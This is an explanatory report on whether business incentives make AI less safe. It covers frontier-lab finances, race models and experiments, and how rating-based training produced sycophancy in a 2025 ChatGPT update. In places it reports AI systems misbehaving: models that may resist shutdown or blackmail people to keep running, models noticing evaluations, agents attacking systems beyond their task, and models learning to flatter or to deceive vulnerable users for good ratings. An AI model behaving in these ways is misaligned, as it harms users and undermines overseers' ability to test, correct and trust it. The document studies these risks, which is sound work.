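# Whether business incentives make AI systems unsafe, and whether a safety-focused lab can counter that pressure

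## What is being claimed about business incentives and AI safety?

Businesses build the most capable AI systems, and people who worry about the technology disagree over how much that matters. Some hold that unsafe AI reaches the public mainly because companies race each other for revenue. Others think that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, and that a charity or a government laboratory would face much the same problem. People also disagree about whether companies founded to put safety first can change how the industry competes or will end up competing like everyone else.

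Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known company of that kind. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute, and called for slower progress. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. By the end of the month, Reuters had seen the prospectus for its public share sale (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The sale took place in November and was the largest stock-market debut on record.

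Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are both frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without having to earn a return for investors. Seven of its former employees started Anthropic in 2021 because, they told Vox two years later, they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. Much of the work they had in mind was on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. (Capabilities are a separate matter: what a model is able to do, whether or not anyone wants it done.)

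Anthropic planned from early on to sell AI. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". Training those models takes a great deal of money, which has to come from investors and customers. In this report, a safety-focused lab is a company that sells AI, or competes at the frontier, in order to make AI safer.

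### Two claims and what each implies

Arguments about these companies tend to run together a claim about causes and a claim about strategy.

The causal claim is that AI is less safe than its developers already know how to make it, because making it safer takes money or time. The claim implies that with the same scientific knowledge but no commercial pressure, labs would release noticeably safer systems. They would test for longer, hold back more models, and move staff and chips from new products to safety work. Some writers call what a lab gives up for safety the alignment tax. Amodei described a small part of it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Lockwood excerpts. He wrote that the long reports Anthropic publishes on the risks of each new model take "substantial pre-release effort that we could have spent on pursuing maximal commercial advantage".

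Amodei evidently believes some version of the causal claim. In the same essay, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would find it very difficult to restrain it at all. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Wang and Soni cite Anthropic's disclosure that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. That looks low for a company with Anthropic's mission, but the figure alone is inconclusive because it doesn't show whether the safety researchers had a good use for more.

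People who think the problem is mainly technical reject the claim that AI systems would be safer without business incentives. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models may be aware when it is evaluating them, which limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. A lab with no investors or rivals would face the same difficulty. It could test a model for an extra six months and still not know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

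The two positions are closer than they look, though, because researchers with more time can learn more. Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, commercial pressure does harm even at a lab that applies every safety method it knows, because it leaves less time to find better ones. The narrow causal claim is therefore that commercial pressure leads labs to skip precautions they know of, and the wider claim is that it also keeps them from doing useful safety research. The wider claim is harder to support with evidence, because nobody can identify the discoveries a slower industry would have made.

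The strategic claim is that a company with a safety mission can change what its rivals find profitable. It implies that OpenAI, Google and others would take fewer precautions today if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI or left the field instead of starting their own company.

In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety because its rivals do or may. Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's safer practice leads its rivals to match it. He says Anthropic set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Rivals might adopt a precaution because customers come to expect it once one supplier offers it, or because it looks less burdensome than they feared. They could, for example, copy a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them.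 Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it", which is the strategic claim stated as a forecast. But in the same prospectus, according to Wang and Soni, it described the returns on its safety spending as unclear. It also warned, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted, that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures. Some of this is the legal caution that any company selling shares will show. Still, a race to the top depends on rivals adopting such measures, and Anthropic said it could not count on that.

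Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose an extra month of testing would make every new model safer, but it costs a month of sales and customers can't tell the difference. All the labs skip it, so the causal claim holds. If a safety-focused lab does the testing anyway, it loses a month of sales and its rivals have no reason to copy it, so the strategic claim fails. Now suppose the labs already do everything they know how to do to make models safe, and the remaining danger comes from ignorance. The causal claim, at least in its narrow form, is then false. But if a safety-focused lab invents a training method that makes models both safer and more dependable, customers will switch to that lab and rivals will have to adopt the method to win them back, so the strategic claim holds.

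Someone who accepts the causal claim but doubts the strategic one has little reason to found or fund a safer company, and good reason to want a common rule that binds every competing lab at once. Amodei's plan partly takes this approach. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but the plan's limits on the rate of progress depend on other companies and on governments.

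A safety-focused lab is also one more strong competitor, so it may push its rivals to move faster while showing them how to be careful. Vox raised this worry with Anthropic in 2023. If rivals copied the lab's precautions, that would establish the strategic claim as stated, but it would not be enough to show that the lab had made the world safer.

### Harms to users and harms to everyone

Whether business incentives make AI systems unsafe depends partly on which harms a person has in mind. Some harms fall on the people who use the product. A chatbot may give bad medical advice or flatter people at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy, and a lonely user may come to depend on it. Other harms fall on people who may never have used the product. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company's filing covers both large-scale misuse, such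 as weapons development and cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which models resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep themselves running.

When an AI product harms its users, they can punish the lab by complaining, cancelling or suing, and they can do so quickly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that several early testers publicly criticised OpenAI's latest model, and that its poor reception was partly to blame for two months of flat revenue. The complaints were mostly about quality rather than safety, but a safety fault that users notice can also cost a lab money. Users who enjoy a model's flattery, however, have no reason to complain about it.

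Harms to everyone are mostly what economists call externalities, meaning costs of a company's actions that fall on others and so don't appear in its own accounts. In 2026, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task. The damage was slight, but outsiders bore it. A customer who gets the working code they wanted has no self-interested reason to leave a supplier over an attack on somebody else.

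AI companies bear some of the cost of the harm they cause, because injured parties can sue and governments can respond with new rules. But an accident can also hurt companies that didn't cause it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, even if its own models were not at fault. A careless lab would then bear only part of the loss from its accident, and careful rivals would bear some of the rest. In the most extreme case, prices carry no information about the risk. The commentator thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if the company's AI kills everyone.

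The claim that business incentives make AI unsafe should therefore be strongest for harms to everyone, and the race to the top should work best for harms that customers can see. Some harms belong to both categories. Anthropic warned that its models might gain access to other people's systems against a user's wishes, and a bank or a hospital would surely pay for a model that stays within its instructions. A safety-focused lab probably has the best chance of success with harms like this, because buyers and the public both want to prevent them.

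### The money at stake

When Vox visited in 2023, investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion, which is less than the company now takes in each month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes gain value when the company does, and the accounts record that gain as a loss.

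Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion after the banks exercised their option to buy extra shares. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar rights, or $1.1 trillion without them. Forlini found the shares trading 45% above the offer price on December 4, which raises the lower valuation to about $1.6 trillion.

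OpenAI is still privately held, so its figures come from leaks and interviews. Forlini, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, put its annualized revenue at the end of November at roughly $50 billion, about 20% below what the company had expected. (Annualized revenue projects revenue from a recent period, sometimes as short as a month, over a full year.) OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), and it hopes to list its shares in 2027.

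The most important figures for the argument about incentives are the amounts both companies have committed to spend. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, about fifteen times its annualized revenue.

Labs make these promises because they can't get enough computing power at short notice for a reasonable price. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explained. In the third quarter, its customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its operating loss. Labs can avoid this expense by booking more capacity ahead.

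Booking too much capacity is also dangerous, because Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company warned that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. The *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes put Anthropic's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, with most of them noncancelable and some payable "regardless of actual usage".

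Anthropic has to keep growing or keep raising money to meet its existing payment obligations. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported from the filing that about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The first sum averages $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. The second averages about $105 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October.

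Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and so its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. If a model is ready to sell and the safety team asks for two more months, older models keep earning, but new customers arrive later or go to a rival. The delay also saves almost nothing, because the lab's payments for computing fall due on the same dates. If the lab rented its computing by the month instead, it could cut its costs while it waited. Shareholders add to the pressure. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the flotation, told Reuters that most of the value will go to whoever is at the frontier.

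None of this forces a lab to release a model it thinks is unsafe. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so either could afford to hold back a model for some months. A lab can also use chips it has already paid for on safety research without paying the supplier more. It would lose the income from selling that capacity, which customers were waiting to buy in Anthropic's last quarter.

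## Why would a company choose less safety than it wants?

A lab's leaders may want to delay a model and have the money to do so, but still release it on schedule because of what their rivals would do in the meantime. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explained the economics of this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They mostly analyse companies as if profit were their only motive. They don't believe this of real AI companies, but they reason that other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, nearly always favour caution, so a purely profit-seeking industry is the worst case.

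### What usually makes companies careful

In most industries, the threat of lawsuits, fines and lost customers gives companies selfish reasons to test what they sell. Askell and colleagues argue that these reasons are weaker for AI. Customers can't judge whether a complex model is safe, just as they can't check the software that flies a plane. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is risky because some accidents may be impossible to undo. Developers may also misjudge the safety of their own models, because neural networks are hard to interpret. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it has no competitors and has to pay for every accident.

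Lawsuits work best when victims can show which company harmed them and the company can afford to pay. If AI-generated text gradually makes people distrust what they read online, no single developer is clearly responsible. A catastrophe might have an obvious culprit but cost more than any company or insurer could pay. A company worth $1 trillion loses everything whether it causes $2 trillion of damage or $200 trillion, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster.

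Regulation could make up for these weaknesses, but officials need to understand the technology in detail to write good rules, and companies can move to countries with laxer ones. When Askell and colleagues were writing, governments had passed few rules aimed specifically at AI.

Competition can lead a lab to skip safety testing that it would otherwise do. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a lab $20 million and prevents accidents that would do $100 million of damage on average. The lab itself would bear $30 million of that damage through lost sales and lawsuits. Without rivals, it would do the testing, because it would spend $20 million to save $30 million. But if a rival would take $40 million of its business during that month, the testing would cost $60 million in all, so the lab would skip it. The rival would skip its own testing for the same reason. If both tested, neither would lose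 business to the other, and each would be $10 million better off than if both skipped it.

Economists call this a collective action problem. Each company does what is best for it, given what it expects the others to do, and they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The same thing happens in a price war, except that customers gain from the low prices. When companies compete by cutting safety, customers and bystanders can lose too.

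Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of unsafe drugs. In the invented example, the lab would go back to testing if it had to pay for $70 million of the damage instead of $30 million. Competition is therefore most dangerous where companies pay for little of the harm they do.

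### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how fast it could work without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster if the team wins. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

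The winner's safety level depends on its capability lead over the runner-up, Δ, and on the teams' enmity, *e*, which is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.6, the runner-up can win with a level of almost 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Staying behind is worth only 0.3, because the leader succeeds 60% of the time and the runner-up values that success at 0.5, so the runner-up overtakes.

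To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could then win only by cutting its own level to just under 0.2. Its expected payoff from staying behind is already 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. Both teams would prefer the leader to take every precaution, which would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the runner-up could then win with a safety level of almost 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8.

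Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. With *n* teams and full information, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), provided that µ is no larger than *e*. If µ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 1 − 1/3, or 67%, with two teams and 1 − 1/6, or 83%, with five. Extra teams add danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. The table gives the risk for µ = 1. (Its full-information figures for enmity 0.5 come from a longer formula that applies when µ is larger than *e*.)

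| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

These percentages show which changes make a race more dangerous, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or safety on such scales. Surprisingly, the teams take the most care when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a runner-up is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front, whereas a team without this information can't tell whether a cut would change the result.

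Later work makes secrecy look less useful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the danger. An earlier version of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, and that the danger comes from discovering they are close.

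### Why the pressure is greatest between level rivals

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes competitive pressure as a slope: how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it puts in a little more effort and its rivals' effort stays the same. If a lottery decided the winner, the slope would be flat because extra effort would gain nothing. It is also flat for a lab so far ahead that it will win anyway, or so far behind that it can't catch up. When two labs are level, a little more effort could decide the winner, so each has the most to gain by moving people and computing power from safety to speed.

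In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found a similar pattern among volunteers competing in simulated patent races. On average, players who were level invested the most in research, followed by those ahead and then those behind. However, the experiment did not involve a tradeoff with safety.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small the margin. A small cut in safety can therefore turn a certain loss into a certain win. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 essay, argues that sudden jumps like this drive the pessimistic result. In a real race, a slower lab might get lucky, so a small cut in safety would only slightly improve a lab's chance of winning.

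Without the cliff, a lab has to weigh a higher chance of winning against a lower chance of a safe result. Suppose a lab and its equally careful rival each have a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of a safe result if they win. Cutting safety work would raise the lab's chance of winning to 55% but lower its chance of a safe result to 76%. If the lab values a safe win by its rival 70% as much as its own, the cut makes it slightly worse off. If it values the rival's safe win only 20% as much, the cut makes it slightly better off. Labs that think badly of each other will therefore still race, but labs that mainly fear a disaster have reason not to cut safety work.

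### What people do in a simulated race

Real companies don't solve equations like these before each release, and they may copy whatever seems to work. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Some simulated developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers work faster by a factor *s* when they skip precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

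When the race is short and the final prize outweighs everything else, the outcome depends on the probability of that setback. If all developers skip precautions, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but may lose it. As a group, they do better by being safe if the probability exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer can also take the whole prize from a safe one, so unsafe behaviour still spreads unless the probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

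If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, all developers earn more by skipping precautions. Above 78%, they learn to be careful without outside help. Between the two, they drift into unsafe work even though they would all earn more by being safe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only in this middle range.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with human players. They paired volunteers recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth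 £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves also earned more points during the race. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

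Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would affect how often the player chose Unsafe. The results supported neither. The main regressions covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. In those rounds, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble didn't predict how often they did so.

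The researchers added the 10% group afterwards, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. The adjustment matters because South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

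The rules of the game may help to explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred people no more than one of 60%. A player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds, against someone who always chose Safe, would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. The risk of a setback would be only about 7% under the 60% maximum and 10% under the 90% maximum. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a small lead is enough to win everything.

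The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to each other. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout.

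The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

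Dafoe's account implies that players should feel strong pressure when they are slightly behind but little when they are far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a theoretical paper on states, also suggests that a country that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderately hostile.

Because every participant had an opponent, the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without competition. It does show that people will often take risks in a race even when they know the rules and would bear the whole setback themselves. Companies have far more at stake than a few pounds. Their lawyers, regulators and reputations should make them more careful, but their shareholders may push them to take more risks. Only evidence from real labs can show how these pressures balance out.

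### Where the argument could fail

All of these models assume that precautions slow developers down, but some precautions, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, also help a lab compete. Dafoe suggests that, in a race, safety should mean only the precautions that don't help a competitor win. Similarly, Askell and colleagues' argument requires only that safety work be less useful for speed than other ways of spending the same money.

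The risk of disaster depends heavily on how much speed a lab gains by cutting corners. If skipping a round of tests saved a lab only a few days, it would rarely change who wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a higher µ means that the winner depends more on differences in talent and resources and less on precautions. With two fully informed teams and enmity 1, raising µ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 23%.

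Another assumption that may be wrong is that being first brings a large prize. Askell and colleagues admit that companies often do better by arriving later, when they can copy the leader's research and see what customers want. Anthropic started six years after OpenAI and now has the higher annualized revenue, so OpenAI's early start didn't keep it ahead on revenue. But if customers keep moving to whichever lab has the best current model, labs still have a reason to hurry before every release, even if being first brings no lasting advantage.

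An open-ended race may still be less dangerous than a short race for one huge prize. In simulations by Han and colleagues, developers who took precautions, or took them as long as their rivals did, outperformed unsafe ones in very long races with a 60% risk of a setback. In those races, what developers earned along the way mattered more than the final prize.

Sharing the prize would also reduce the pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model by Armstrong and colleagues that the winner will give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If all the firms pledge half and value the good causes as highly as their own profits, enmity falls by half. For two fully informed teams that start with enmity 1, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. The same pledge would reduce the risk less if the firms cared less about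 the good causes.

The argument also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so a careful team gains little protection by dropping out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studthe case of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. It found that once there are enough firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI would now do them more harm than good on average. As Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

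If a disaster ruined only the firm that caused it, careful rivals could wait for a reckless one to fail and then take its customers. That should make racing less attractive, but it wouldn't remove the pressure. The volunteers in the experiment risked only their own winnings and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Dafoe argues more generally that people in a contest may rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up.

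Most real accidents would fall between these two cases. The company responsible would probably lose the most, but careful rivals could suffer too, for example from the public backlash that Anthropic warned its investors about.

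## Does selling AI train unsafe behaviour into it?

In the models of companies racing to build AI, competition leads labs to skip precautions. Selling AI may also do harm more directly, because labs train their systems on customers' reactions. If people like answers that are bad for them, this training makes such answers more common.

### How a rating changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a raw language model into ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's answers to prompts and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

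Whether training pushes a model towards flattery depends on how much weight user ratings get relative to the lab's main signal. Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on opening a café, and the model produces a frank answer and a flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the lab's signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, at 0.72 to 0.68.

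Training on user ratings can make a chatbot flatter people even if nobody at the lab wants it to. If the chatbot praises a user's plan for a café, the user may give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the lab may never find out if the café goes bankrupt. After many adjustments based on such ratings, the model may also flatter people in conversations that no user rated.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

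OpenAI has described one case of this in detail. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal.

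OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Before release, the new version did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, where OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

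OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users. Managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions. They released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

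OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT started to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It had earlier said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would also give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help prevent advice that people come to regret, but it would help less against flattery that they continue to enjoy.

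### How usage figures affected the decision

The A/B test measured whether users came back as well as whether they liked the answers. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company tested several versions of the update. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI chose it because of its performance figures.

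The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it. Going back further would have made ChatGPT less sycophantic but also less capable, so OpenAI's choice is a clear example of a trade-off between safety and capability.

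In early 2023, OpenAI started measuring how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs the product, said this was controversial because researchers cared about impressive demonstrations and didn't see why usage mattered. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable when someone returns for help with spreadsheets, but the figure also counts people who can't stop talking to the chatbot.

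Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, higher usage was not a sign that users were doing well.

The pressure continued after the April episode. OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

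Two months later, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". This kind of data had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, though Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects. One person who worked on GPT-4o said the signals had given daily usage a "wow" bump. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) reported that Altman also wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. Pleasing users can therefore bring a lab publicity as well as revenue.

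### Do people prefer a model that flatters them?

Training on users' ratings would remove flattery if users disliked it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users dislike flattery. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

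They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read an AI response that told them they were either right or wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

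A later version of the paper in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. The Decoder reported that telling people a response came from an AI didn't reduce the effect. Participants called the flattering and non-flattering models objective at the same rate, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). If customers can't tell that a model is flattering them, the flattery won't prompt them to switch to a franker one.

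The experiments probably exaggerate how much a lab gains from flattery. In the live experiment, each person talked to only one model, which either took their side or treated their behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and the researchers compared the two groups' ratings. Few companies would sell the second kind of model, and people might like a balanced adviser just as much as a flatterer. Cheng and colleagues also asked people whether they would return, but didn't observe whether they did. OpenAI's test of HH measured actual returns, and the result was consistent with theirs, although the company hasn't published the figures.

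Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

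A lab that looks only at average ratings could easily miss harm to a small group of users. OpenAI estimated, from a sample of conversations, that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It did not estimate how many of these cases ChatGPT had made worse. An A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average even if the new model harmed all of them.

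### Training models to win sales, votes and attention

Businesses that buy AI may train it for their own purposes, and the people this harms may not be the lab's customers. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small, freely available models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

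For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check messages about new products, candidates and articles for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows how often GPT-4o found harmful content before and after training with text feedback.

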